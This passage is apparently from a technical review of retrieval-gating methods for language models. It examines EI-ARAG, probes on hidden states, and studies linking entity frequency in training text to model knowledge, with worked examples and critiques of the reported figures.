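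The paper's efficiency claim holds against prompting but not against the popularity threshold. Extracting the layer 1 vectors took 0.0443 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.3885 seconds for LLaMA 2 to generate a yes or no. Total latency, including generating the answer, was 1,744 milliseconds for EI-ARAG, 2,328 for the better prompt and 1,740 for the popularity threshold. EI-ARAG took about as long as the threshold even though it retrieved on 12 percent fewer of all the questions.

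### Frequency in the plots, benefit in the labels

Huang and colleagues explain these results by entity frequency. As direct evidence, they plotted the LLaMA 2 vectors for all the director questions in PopQA in two dimensions at several layers, colouring each point by the logarithm of the entity's frequency. At layer 0 the colours were mixed, but at higher layers questions about frequent and rare films formed clear patterns. The classifier also worked fairly well on layer 0, so Huang and colleagues suspect that frequency is present there too, in a form that a two-dimensional plot cannot show. This is reasonable, because such a plot can easily hide a direction that a probe would find.

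The colours probably show PopQA's page views, although the caption describes them as frequency in the pre-training data. Meta has not released LLaMA 2's training text, so Huang and colleagues could not have counted mentions in it. The paper also describes Mallen and colleagues' threshold as corpus frequency in one place and as popularity on Wikipedia in another. The distinction matters because page views may correlate with visible features of a title, such as its language or length.

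Length alone can move a point in the layer 0 plot. Suppose the words that all director questions share make up T tokens with average vector t, and a film's title has k tokens with average vector s. The pooled vector is then

h̄ = (T·t + k·s) / (T + k)

As k grows, the point moves away from t and towards s. If popular films tend to have shorter titles, the colours will partly reflect title length. Much the same is true at layer 1, because the words before the title can't receive any information from it. Colouring the same points by number of tokens would be an easy way to check for this effect.

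The classifier itself never learned to predict frequency, because its labels record whether retrieval helped. Any link between the two runs through what the model knows, and the results table shows how loose that link is. LLaMA 2 was right on 24.64 percent of the questions from memory and on 29.55 percent with retrieval, and the oracle's 37.62 percent is the share that it got right in at least one of the two ways. It follows that:

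- retrieval corrected a wrong answer on 13.0 percent of the questions (37.62 − 24.64)
- retrieval spoiled a right answer on 8.1 percent (37.62 − 29.55)
- the model was right both times on 16.6 percent (24.64 − 8.07)
- the model was wrong both times on 62.4 percent

By the stated rule, only the 13.0 percent in the first group should get the label 1. A question about a very obscure film will often fall into the last group, since the search engine may not find a useful passage either. It then gets the label 0, as does a question about a famous film that the model answers from memory. A classifier that followed these labels closely would therefore not rank questions by frequency.

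Judging by the retrieval rates, Huang and colleagues may have used another rule in practice. For every model and both datasets, the oracle's retrieval rate is exactly the share of questions that the model gets wrong from memory (for LLaMA 2 on PopQA, 100 − 24.64 = 75.36 percent). So the oracle retrieves whenever the model would otherwise fail, even when retrieval doesn't help. EI-ARAG's retrieval rate of 57.89 percent is also hard to explain if only about 13 percent of its training labels were 1. Labels that mark the model's failures would fit better with the idea that the classifier relies on entity frequency, though it would still be predicting whether the model knows the answer rather than how frequent the entity is.

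### What changes between layer 0 and layer 1

To choose a layer, Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on vectors from six different depths of LLaMA 2.

| Layer | Accuracy on PopQA (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38.54 |
| 1 | 40.98 |
| 5 | 40.97 |
| 10 | 41.13 |
| 15 | 41.09 |
| Last | 40.86 |

Accuracy rises by 2.4 points from layer 0 to layer 1 and then stays flat. Huang and colleagues therefore use layer 1, which takes less computation than the later layers.

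These figures are on a different scale from the main results. Even the classifier on layer 0 scores higher than the main table's oracle, which is impossible if both tables measure the same thing. The paper describes the layer scores as averaged on all subsets of PopQA, which may mean that each of the 16 question types counts equally, regardless of size. If so, a 2.4-point rise in the average could come from a 39-point rise in a single small type. The layer table also has no error bars and no rows for always or never retrieving, so readers can't tell how much of the 38.54 percent comes from the gate.

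There is still a good reason to expect some gain at layer 1, because pooling at layer 0 discards word order. Grouped by token, the pooled vector is

h̄(0) = (1/N) Σ n_v e_v

Here e_v is the input embedding of token v, n_v is the number of times it occurs in the question, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that "Michael" has the vector (2, 0) and "Jordan" has (0, 4). Then the average is

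- for "Michael Jordan": [(2, 0) + (0, 4)] / 2 = (1, 2)
- for "Jordan Michael": [(0, 4) + (2, 0)] / 2 = (1, 2)

No classifier can separate these two names at layer 0. Some models, such as GPT-Neo, add a position vector to each input embedding, but this doesn't help because the position vectors have the same sum in either order.

Now add a toy version of the first transformer block. It has no MLP, and its attention adds to each vector the plain average of that vector and all earlier ones. For "Michael Jordan", the new vectors are

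- "Michael": (2, 0) + (2, 0) = (4, 0)
- "Jordan": (0, 4) + (1, 2) = (1, 6)

and their average is (2.5, 3). For "Jordan Michael" they are

- "Jordan": (0, 4) + (0, 4) = (0, 8)
- "Michael": (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2)

with an average of (1.5, 5). The two names now have different vectors, because the second token has received information from the first but not the other way round.

The 2.4-point gain at layer 1 may partly reflect a record of how often the whole name occurred, but it could also come from anything else that the first block makes easier to read, including the language of a title or the kind of thing it names. A question's layer 0 vector already contains the information that both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present, and a three-layer network could in principle learn that this combination means a famous person. But it would have to learn this from about 10,500 labelled questions, few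 of which share a name. At layer 1, LLaMA 2 has already begun to combine the tokens, using weights trained on trillions of words.

The first block's MLP, which needs no neighbouring tokens, could also produce some of the gain. Recomputing layer 1 with each token attending only to itself would be one way to isolate the MLP's effect. If the gain remained, it would not come from combining the tokens of a name.

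### Clues in the question templates

PopQA's fixed templates also give the classifier information unrelated to frequency. "What color is …?" and "Who was the composer of …?" use different words, so a classifier can identify the relation at any layer, including layer 0. The relation matters a great deal for retrieval, and Mallen and colleagues already varied their threshold by relation. EI-ARAG may have learned a similar rule, such as "retrieve for composers but not for countries". Huang and colleagues don't report results for a gate that uses only the relation type, which would show how much of EI-ARAG's accuracy this explains.

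Two of the templates give layer 1 an advantage that comes purely from word order. "What is [subject] the capital of?" and "What is the capital of [subject]?" contain exactly the same words. Filled in with "Luxembourg", both produce the same pooled vector at layer 0, so the classifier can't tell the two relations apart by their wording until layer 1. If the 16 relations count equally in the layer table, these two make up an eighth of the score.

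*Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) uses a probe to extract the name of a source from a question so that a retrieval system can filter documents by source. The probe worked better on the first layers than on the middle ones, which the paper attributes to the name being visible in the question. A probe that performs well at layer 1 may therefore mostly be recognising words.

### How other gates compare

The two broadest comparisons of 2025 did not include EI-ARAG, but they tested close relatives and several alternatives that need less compute. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on six question sets with Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Measures based on internal states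 generally ranked lower than the others, both in the accuracy of the final answers and in separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

SeaKR, a system that retrieves when the model's internal states suggest uncertainty, was an exception on simple questions. Its AUROC for identifying questions the model could answer without retrieval was 0.78 on TriviaQA, against 0.72 for mean entropy. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where answers require several facts, it fell to 0.37, worse than guessing. SeaKR also needs a lot of computation, averaging 14.6 model calls per simple question.

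Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that gates based on internal states are harder to transfer to new data. They infer this from measures of the complexity of the function each gate has to learn. When they trained gates on one dataset and tested them on another, most methods did not differ significantly, so the conclusion is plausible but not well established.

Several members of the same team then trained gates that decide when to look things up without using the language model. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained them on 27 features of the question and its entities, including page views, counts in a reference collection and the type of question. The table shows some of their results for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each test set has 500 questions, so one point of accuracy is five questions.

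| Gate | Natural Questions: accuracy (%) | Retrievals per question | TriviaQA: accuracy (%) | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 0 | 63.6 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6 | 1.00 | 61.0 | 1.00 |
| SeaKR (internal states) | 40.6 | 1.00 | 65.6 | 1.00 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.2 | 0.81 | 64.0 | 0.26 |
| Page views | 49.8 | 0.92 | 63.2 | 0.15 |
| Counts in a reference collection | 49.8 | 0.96 | 63.2 | 0.04 |
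| Question type | 49.6 | 0.88 | 64.0 | 0.29 |
| Perfect gate | 60.8 | 0.55 | 73.6 | 0.36 |

Marina and colleagues conclude that question features match uncertainty measures without any extra model calls. The accuracies are close, but mainly because none of these gates is very selective about which questions get retrieval. On Natural Questions, where retrieval usually helps, the gates based on page views and counts almost always retrieve. On TriviaQA, where it usually hurts, they rarely retrieve and score slightly lower than never retrieving. They have learned which policy suits each dataset, but little about individual questions. The perfect gate scores about 10 points higher on Natural Questions and 8 points higher on TriviaQA. SeaKR retrieves once per question on both datasets, so its good AUROC on TriviaQA did not lead to selective retrieval.

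The TriviaQA results also show how much a gate's value depends on the rest of the system. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval with Google raised LLaMA 2's accuracy by 15 points. Here, retrieval with a keyword search of Wikipedia lowered the newer Llama 3.1's accuracy by 2.6 points. A classifier trained on labels from the first system would make many bad decisions in the second.

Other hidden-state gates have had better results than SeaKR, and most of them read deeper layers than EI-ARAG. *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) first lets the model write a short rationale and an answer, then pools the hidden states of that text from layer 6 upward in the 18-layer Gemma 2B. It averaged 35.8 percent accuracy over five datasets, compared with 29.2 percent without retrieval and 27.4 percent with a single retrieval for every question. With the larger Mistral 7B, its lead over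 a single retrieval shrank to 2.3 points.

Deciding after the model has generated an answer is slower but better informed. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) finds that hidden states indicate fairly well before generation whether a model will be right, and do so better afterwards. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) estimate this without generating an answer or training a classifier. They append a question about whether the model can answer accurately, compute the probability of "Yes" at every layer and at the last few tokens, and average these values with most weight on the last layer and token. On TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of only 0.65 with the small model Phi-3.

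A trained probe can do much better, at least on questions with an obvious range of difficulty. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden states from all layers to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models. Using the prediction to start the response with a short sentence for or against a tool call cut calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. But the hard tasks include sums with trillion-sized numbers and questions about invented entities, so the wording may have revealed much about which tasks were hard. Because the model has to process the prompt anyway, the probe added less than a millisecond per task, which weakens the main practical argument for stopping at layer 1.

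*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for invented names. A probe that reads the prompt separated real entities from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, much better than methods that wait for the model to generate text. A gate that detects invented names could prevent some confident false answers, but it may still not detect that a model lacks a particular fact about a real film.

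How much these probes improve on predictions from the question's wording alone seems to depend heavily on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct and compared them with four classifiers that received no hidden states. One of the four used only the words in the question and ignored their order, so it closely resembles a classifier on a pooled layer 0 vector. On PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best of the four by 24.9 points. The margin was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the gap between Llama and Qwen. Kazei suspects that the gap comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would answer confidently but wrongly. Because the margin varies so much between models, EI-ARAG's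 results on LLaMA 2 are a poor guide to how well the method would work on another model family.

Fine-tuning can remove the need to read hidden states, but the model is then no longer frozen. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in words and retrieves when the stated confidence is low. This method outperformed two older systems that retrieve when token-level signals indicate uncertainty, and it retrieved far less often. The yes-or-no prompts may therefore have failed with LLaMA 2 more because the model was not trained to answer them than because asking is a poor method.

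### Gates that use counts directly

A system with access to the training text can count how often an entity appears. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with OLMo 2, a family of open models trained on about 4 trillion tokens of public text. It retrieves before answering if the entities in a question have an average count below 1,000. It then checks each sentence the model writes, and retrieves again if two entities that the sentence connects never occur near each other in the training text. On two sets of multi-step questions, it gave the exact right answer 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the best of the competing methods, which included SeaKR.

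This is good evidence for using training-text statistics to decide when to retrieve, but weaker evidence for using entity frequency. The second check depends on how often two entities occur together, which is closer to counting facts. Results were also stable when Min and colleagues set the frequency threshold anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million. One possible reason is that averaging hides rare entities. If a question mentions one entity with 5 occurrences and another with 2 million, the average is about a million, and the default rule does not retrieve. The second check may then catch many of the resulting errors.

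Counts from OLMo 2's training text also improved results for models with private training data, including a gain of 8.7 points for GPT-5-chat on one of the two question sets. Large web collections overlap enough that counts from one can substitute for counts from another. This removes part of the motivation for EI-ARAG, which Huang and colleagues designed for cases where only the company that trained the model can count entities in its training data.

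A probe trained on real counts would test their explanation far more directly than one trained on labels of whether retrieval helps. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) propose such a probe in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*. A regression on hidden states would predict how many times the relevant fact occurs in the training text, and the system would retrieve when the predicted count is low. A second probe would predict how evenly the training text is divided between competing answers. The text may contain almost nothing about the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, so retrieval should help. Dey and colleagues suggest extra reasoning instead for the same question about Chelsea, because the text contains a series of former coaches.

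In their preliminary experiment with LLaMA 2 on Natural Questions, retrieving only when needed scored 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than always retrieving. The experiment used two existing uncertainty scores instead of the proposed probes, so it doesn't test whether hidden states can predict the counts. Training the probes would require a model whose training text is public, which rules out LLaMA 2.

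## Studies of models whose training text can be counted

Several models have public training text. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J and Pythia on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models. Researchers use software to count entity mentions in these collections, and the counts depend on what the software treats as a mention.

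### What counts as a mention

The simplest way to count a name is to search for exact copies of it. A table of counts for every five-token sequence in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and many names are longer than five tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array instead, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "a rose is a rose", the list gives the two places where "a rose" begins, then the one where "is a rose" begins, then the two where "rose" begins. All copies of a string are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last.

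String search confuses entities that share a name and misses indirect mentions, such as "the team" in an article about the Buffalo Bills. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by annotating the entity mentions in English Wikipedia, on which 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters were then trained. The annotations combine hyperlinks added by Wikipedia's editors, an entity linker that picks the most likely entity from the context, and a coreference model that identifies what phrases such as "the team" refer to. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens and about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

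They compared this index with string search on 1,000 entities, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each retrieved passage mentioned the entity. More than 97 percent of the index's passages did, however many it retrieved. As the number of passages grew, the share fell to 84 percent for a case-sensitive search on the entity's main name, and to 27 percent for a search that ignored case and included every alias listed in Wikidata. The coreference model hardly improved the results, but Gemini judged each passage in isolation and often could not resolve pronouns such as "his", so this test probably understates the coreference model's benefit.

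Removing ambiguous aliases before counting should avoid the worst of these errors. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training text with infini-gram, which took 16 large machines a week. They then used GPT-4.1 to remove aliases that commonly refer to something else, such as "us" for the United States. An entity's exposure is the number of times its name or any remaining alias occurs, without double counting. This measure still misses phrases like "the team", and it can't distinguish two people who share a full name.

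Whether aliases belong in the count depends on whether models store facts separately under each name. If they do, only the count for the name in the question matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 13 models about 14,672 facts under different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Differences in spelling or punctuation rarely changed the result, but initialisms such as "NYT" often did.

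Nishida and colleagues ran an entity linker on the Pile and on a tenth of OLMo 2's training text to count how often each name appeared and how often each entity appeared under any name. Both counts were associated with accuracy, and using them together often predicted accuracy better than the name count alone. Texts about "Pelé" therefore probably help a model answer questions about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", so a measure of entity frequency should include aliases. But a single total doesn't show how much more easily a model answers questions that use one name than questions that use another.

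A total for the whole collection also doesn't show how often a model has seen a name partway through training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) solved this by counting names in the exact sequences that OLMo received, batch by batch in training order. Their counts agreed closely with those from WIMBD, a tool that searches whole documents (a line fitted to the two sets had a slope of 0.94). Batch counts are also better for measuring how often two names appear together, because a long document may mention them many pages apart.

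### Substitutes for counting

For all other models, the practical question is which substitute comes closest to exposure. Mozafari and colleagues compared it with Wikipedia page views and with the popularity judgments of two OLMo models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected the judgments in two ways. In one, the model rated an entity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into scores θ such that

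P(model picks i over j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j)

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with exposure, averaged over people, places, organisations, works of art and products.

| Measure | All 2,000 entities | Rarest 1,000 | Most frequent 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, ratings | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, ratings | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
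| 32B model, pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The first column looks better than it is because of how the study chose its entities. For each of the five types, Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 entities and kept only the 200 with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest. Suppose a measure separates these two groups perfectly but orders the entities within each group at random. If ranks run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12, and the group averages are 1/4 and 3/4, which gives a covariance of 1/16. The correlation is then

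ρ = (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75

Page views score 0.76 and clearly distinguish very famous entities from very obscure ones, but the study doesn't show how well they order the 92 percent in between. The low correlations among the rarest entities are also hard to interpret, since many of those entities probably differ by only a few mentions.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments correlate more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. The table has no correlation between judgments and page views, so it can't confirm this directly, but it gives good indirect support for rare entities. Among these, page views correlate with exposure at only 0.10, so judgments that merely reflected page views should correlate with exposure no better than that, but the 32B model's pairwise judgments correlate with it at 0.31. Some of the difference could come from the prompts, which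 listed each entity's aliases, because famous entities tend to have more aliases and every alias can add to the exposure count.

Search engine hits are a cruder substitute for counts in the training text. Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) counted Google hits for phrases from an entity dataset in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*. The hits had a rank correlation of 0.58 with exact counts in BookCorpus, a collection of books that is part of BERT's training text. They correlated much more strongly with the probabilities that BERT and LLaMA gave to the phrases (0.87 and 0.85). But the rarest quarter of the phrases averaged almost 12 tokens ("the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force"), while the most common quarter averaged 1.2 ("the film"). Long phrases have few hits and are hard to predict word for word, so length alone could produce much of this stronger correlation.

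When a modern model's training text is not public, counts from a different training collection are probably the best substitute, as the results of Min and colleagues with GPT-5-chat suggest. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) takes its counts from Dolma, the training text of the OLMo models, and also applies them to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, although nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows how much these models' training text overlaps with Dolma.

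### Linear relations and shared mentions

Merullo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking real counts to hidden states. They studied how models get from a subject, such as France, to the object of a relation, such as its capital. In general this computation is nonlinear, but for some relations a linear formula approximates it well. The formula is called a linear relational embedding (LRE):

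o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object, and β is a scaling factor. To find W and b, researchers run the model on a few example subjects s_i. Let f be the model's own computation from s to o, and J_i its Jacobian at s_i, the matrix that describes how small changes in s_i change the output. Then

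W = average of J_i

b = average of [f(s_i) − βJ_i s_i]

At β = 1, the formula is an averaged first-order Taylor approximation. In practice, the part that all subjects share tends to dominate, so the formula returns much the same object for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to the part that depends on the subject.

Researchers evaluate an LRE with two scores. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE's top prediction matches the model's. Causality measures whether the LRE can be used to control the model. To make the model name Tokyo as the capital of France, a researcher takes the object vectors o for Paris and o′ for Tokyo and adds

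Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

to the hidden state for France, where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The edit succeeds if the model then answers "Tokyo", and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

Suppose that β = 1, that W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and that b = (1, 0). If France has the vector (1, 3), the LRE gives (3, 3) for Paris. If the vector for Tokyo is (5, 1), the required change is W⁺(2, −2) = (1, −2). The edited vector is (2, 1), and the LRE maps it to (5, 1), the vector for Tokyo. A real model may still answer "Paris", because the LRE only approximates what the model does.

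Across relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text, at 0.66 with counts of the subject alone, and at 0.59 with counts of the object alone. Entities that often occur together are also frequent individually, so the three counts overlap a lot. Still, the order fits the results of Kandpal and colleagues, who also found that shared mentions predict a model's knowledge better than mentions of one entity do.

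Causality was consistently high once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together an average of 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. It did not matter when in training these occurrences came. Some relations below these thresholds also had high causality, so this much exposure is usually sufficient but not necessary. The two OLMo figures suggest that a larger model needs fewer examples, though two models are weak evidence. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with altered counts, so frequent relations may have high causality partly for other reasons, such as being simpler.

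In a follow-up, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found weaker correlations in a newer model. They fitted LREs for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with joint counts, 0.57 with object counts and 0.14 with subject counts. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness, whereas Merullo and colleagues measured causality, so the weaker correlations are not a failed replication. Rohweder and colleagues also counted every document with both literal names anywhere in it, and ignored aliases. With 28 relations, the 95 percent interval around 0.46 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, which is too wide to show whether joint counts or object counts matter more.

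Rohweder and colleagues' best predictor came from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" rather than from a count. They used the prompt to estimate what the model was likely to say about each entity, then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's own answer to the relation's question. The scores correlated at 0.74 with faithfulness, although the readout used no information about the relation. They conclude that a relation is close to linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. Frequent joint mentions would be one way to make an answer prominent, which would explain why counts only partly predict linearity.

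One of their smaller experiments does suggest an effect of rarity. They selected 22 countries for which the model correctly named both the capital and the largest city. The LRE gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but 5 of the 13 added countries, which are rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it answered "Paris". The sample is small, but because the model itself answered correctly for all 22, the experiment separates how a fact is represented from whether the model knows it.

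### Predicting counts from relation scores

Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict counts from a model's LREs. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, on scores from OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J without using any of GPT-J's counts. They considered a prediction correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

The random forest predicted 65 percent of object counts correctly. A forest that used only the log probabilities of the model's answers reached 42 percent, and always guessing the average count reached 31 percent. LREs therefore contain information about frequency that the model's confidence in its answers does not. But the method transfers unevenly between models. When Merullo and colleagues trained it on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, it was right 49 percent of the time.

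The random forest's inputs are log probabilities and scores for how well an LRE works on a particular fact, not raw hidden states. They therefore depend on the subject and the relation as well as on the object whose count it predicts. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in the training text. For the fact that she is Prince William's mother, the forest predicted 5,826, which is too low by a factor of 4.7 but close enough to count as correct. For the fact that she is Prince Harry's mother, it predicted 131, which is too low by a factor of 207. A probe on Diana's own hidden state would give the same estimate for both facts if the vector were the same.

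This makes the method unsuitable for deciding whether to look up *Rashomon*. A system would need known facts about the film and an LRE for each relation, and by then it would hardly need to estimate the film's frequency. The method is more useful for studying private training text. A researcher with a list of well-known facts about a subject could estimate, to within a factor of about ten, how much text about it the model was trained on. The researcher would probably have to average over many facts to avoid errors like the one for Prince Harry.

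### Learning and forgetting

With *LMEnt*, Gottesman and colleagues can study how frequency affects learning during training, because they know which passages, and so which entities, each model received at every step. They tested the models on PopQA and compared accuracy with five measures: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, the number of passages mentioning each, and the number mentioning both. The number of passages mentioning both tracked accuracy best, including for models trained on much broader text than Wikipedia. A rule based only on page views of the subject, like that of Mallen and colleagues, therefore misses useful information.

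Among Gottesman and colleagues' models, which had 170 million to 1 billion parameters, size affected accuracy mainly on facts whose two entities shared at least 100 passages. The models correctly answered 66 percent of the questions about these frequent pairs, but only 7.4 percent of PopQA as a whole. An early OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, trained on far more text, also scored 66 percent on the frequent pairs. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly. A count that includes every "he" and "the team" is more complete, but it gives those mentions the same weight as explicit names, which help models learn more.

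Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps to study learning over time. For each interval, they counted how often the two entities of a fact appeared together and recorded whether the model had started or stopped answering correctly. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, but also more likely to forget them. Learning outweighed forgetting, and the net gain was larger for frequent facts. The researchers could not explain why both rates increase with frequency.

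Part of the explanation may be how the percentages are calculated. They appear to be shares of all facts that occurred in an interval, including those the model never knew and so couldn't forget. Suppose a model knows 20 out of 1,000 rare facts and 600 out of 1,000 frequent ones. If it forgets a quarter of the rare facts it knows and a tenth of the frequent ones, it has forgotten 0.5 percent of all the rare facts and 6 percent of all the frequent ones, even though its knowledge of frequent facts is more stable. Dividing the number of forgotten facts by the number known at the start of each interval would remove this effect.

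At the other extreme are entities that occur only once in the training text. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 correctly answered 54 percent of multiple-choice questions about such entities with 7 billion parameters and 68 percent with 32 billion, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models were much less stable when they had to produce the facts themselves. *LUMOS* interprets this as knowledge that a model can recognise but not reliably recall, similar to what Calderon and colleagues found in Gemini-3-Pro. However, the scores are weak evidence that a model can learn a fact from a single mention, because some of these entities probably occur more than once under other names, and a model can often rule out wrong options without knowing anything about the entity.

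### Frequency as a first guess

Frequency also affects which answer a model prefers before it has learned the right one. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as which of two countries is larger by area. France is mentioned 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's training text and Brazil 67.3 million times, but Brazil is about 15 times as large, so a model that picks the more frequent name will wrongly choose France.

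At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues predicted the model's choices with a logistic regression:

P(model picks the first entity) = σ(w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂) + c)

Here n₁ and n₂ count how often the two entities have occurred so far in training, under all their names, and v₁ and v₂ are their true values, such as their areas. For France and Brazil, the first logarithm is 1.15, which favours France, and the second is −2.74, which favours Brazil. Because the models answered every question in both orders, the constant c measures a preference for the first or last name in the prompt. Chan and colleagues measured how much each term matters by removing it and seeing how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices.

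The first models were small, with 163 million parameters, and were trained on natural text mixed with varying amounts of synthetic comparison sentences. At first they tended to choose the more frequent entity, regardless of how many comparison sentences the text contained. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had mostly faded by step 1,000. When comparison sentences made up 1 percent of the text, the models then went straight to using the true values. With fewer comparison sentences, they next favored one position in the prompt. The models trained with 0.1 percent started to use the true values at around step 2,500, while those trained with 0.01 percent or none never did.

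Chan and colleagues then changed the training text so that all entities occurred about equally often. The early preference for frequent entities became much weaker, and the models learned the right method sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers altered the frequencies themselves. However, evening out the counts meant choosing different passages, for example fewer about American politics, so other features of the text changed too.

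In OLMo 2 models, the phases mostly came in the same order. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The model with 13 billion learned to after about 1 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion after about 400 billion. At the first public checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that ask for the smaller value. The more frequent entity is usually wrong in those 9, so partial knowledge of the right answers can't explain why the model chose it early in training. The small models still had a weaker bias late in training, and were more accurate when the more frequent entity was the right answer.

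These experiments show that frequency influences the models' behaviour, but not that the models represent how frequent an entity is. Chan and colleagues compared the models' scores for the first token at which the two names differ. Early in training, a model could prefer "France" to "Brazil" because its token is more common. Cho and colleagues found that output embeddings encode token frequency very early in training, which fits this explanation well. For countries, word frequency and entity frequency are too similar to separate the two explanations. Films with titles made of common words would be a better test.

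### The missing probe

No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict exact entity counts at every layer of a model. Chan and colleagues list the question of whether internal representations track entity frequency as future work. The models in *LMEnt* would suit a first study because they come with linked mentions for every training step, although the largest has only 1 billion parameters.

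Two studies come close to testing whether entity frequency can be read from a model's representations. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tries to recover an entity's full name from hidden states at different layers and splits the results by how often the name occurs in the Pile. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly, without any context. Success depended mainly on the name's frequency, more than on its length in tokens. Frequency thus affects how completely a hidden state represents a name, but recovering a name does not show that its count can be recovered too.

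Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, come closer to a frequency probe. They took the names of real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and had Google's Gemma 4 invent similar ones. They then trained a logistic regression at each layer of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to distinguish real names from invented ones using the hidden state at the final token of the name. The AUROC peaked just before the middle layer, and the peak exceeded 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters.

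To check the labels, Srinivas and colleagues searched the Pile for a sample of 1,000 names per relation. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name occurred at most twice. These counts confirm that most of the labels are right, but the labels reduce frequency to two widely separated groups. A probe could reach the same score by detecting that a name sounds like one of Gemma's inventions. Even if the probe detects exposure, its score doesn't show whether the hidden state distinguishes 100 mentions from 10,000. Srinivas and colleagues could have tested this on the part of their data for which they had counts, by regressing the logarithm of the count on the hidden states of real names alone.

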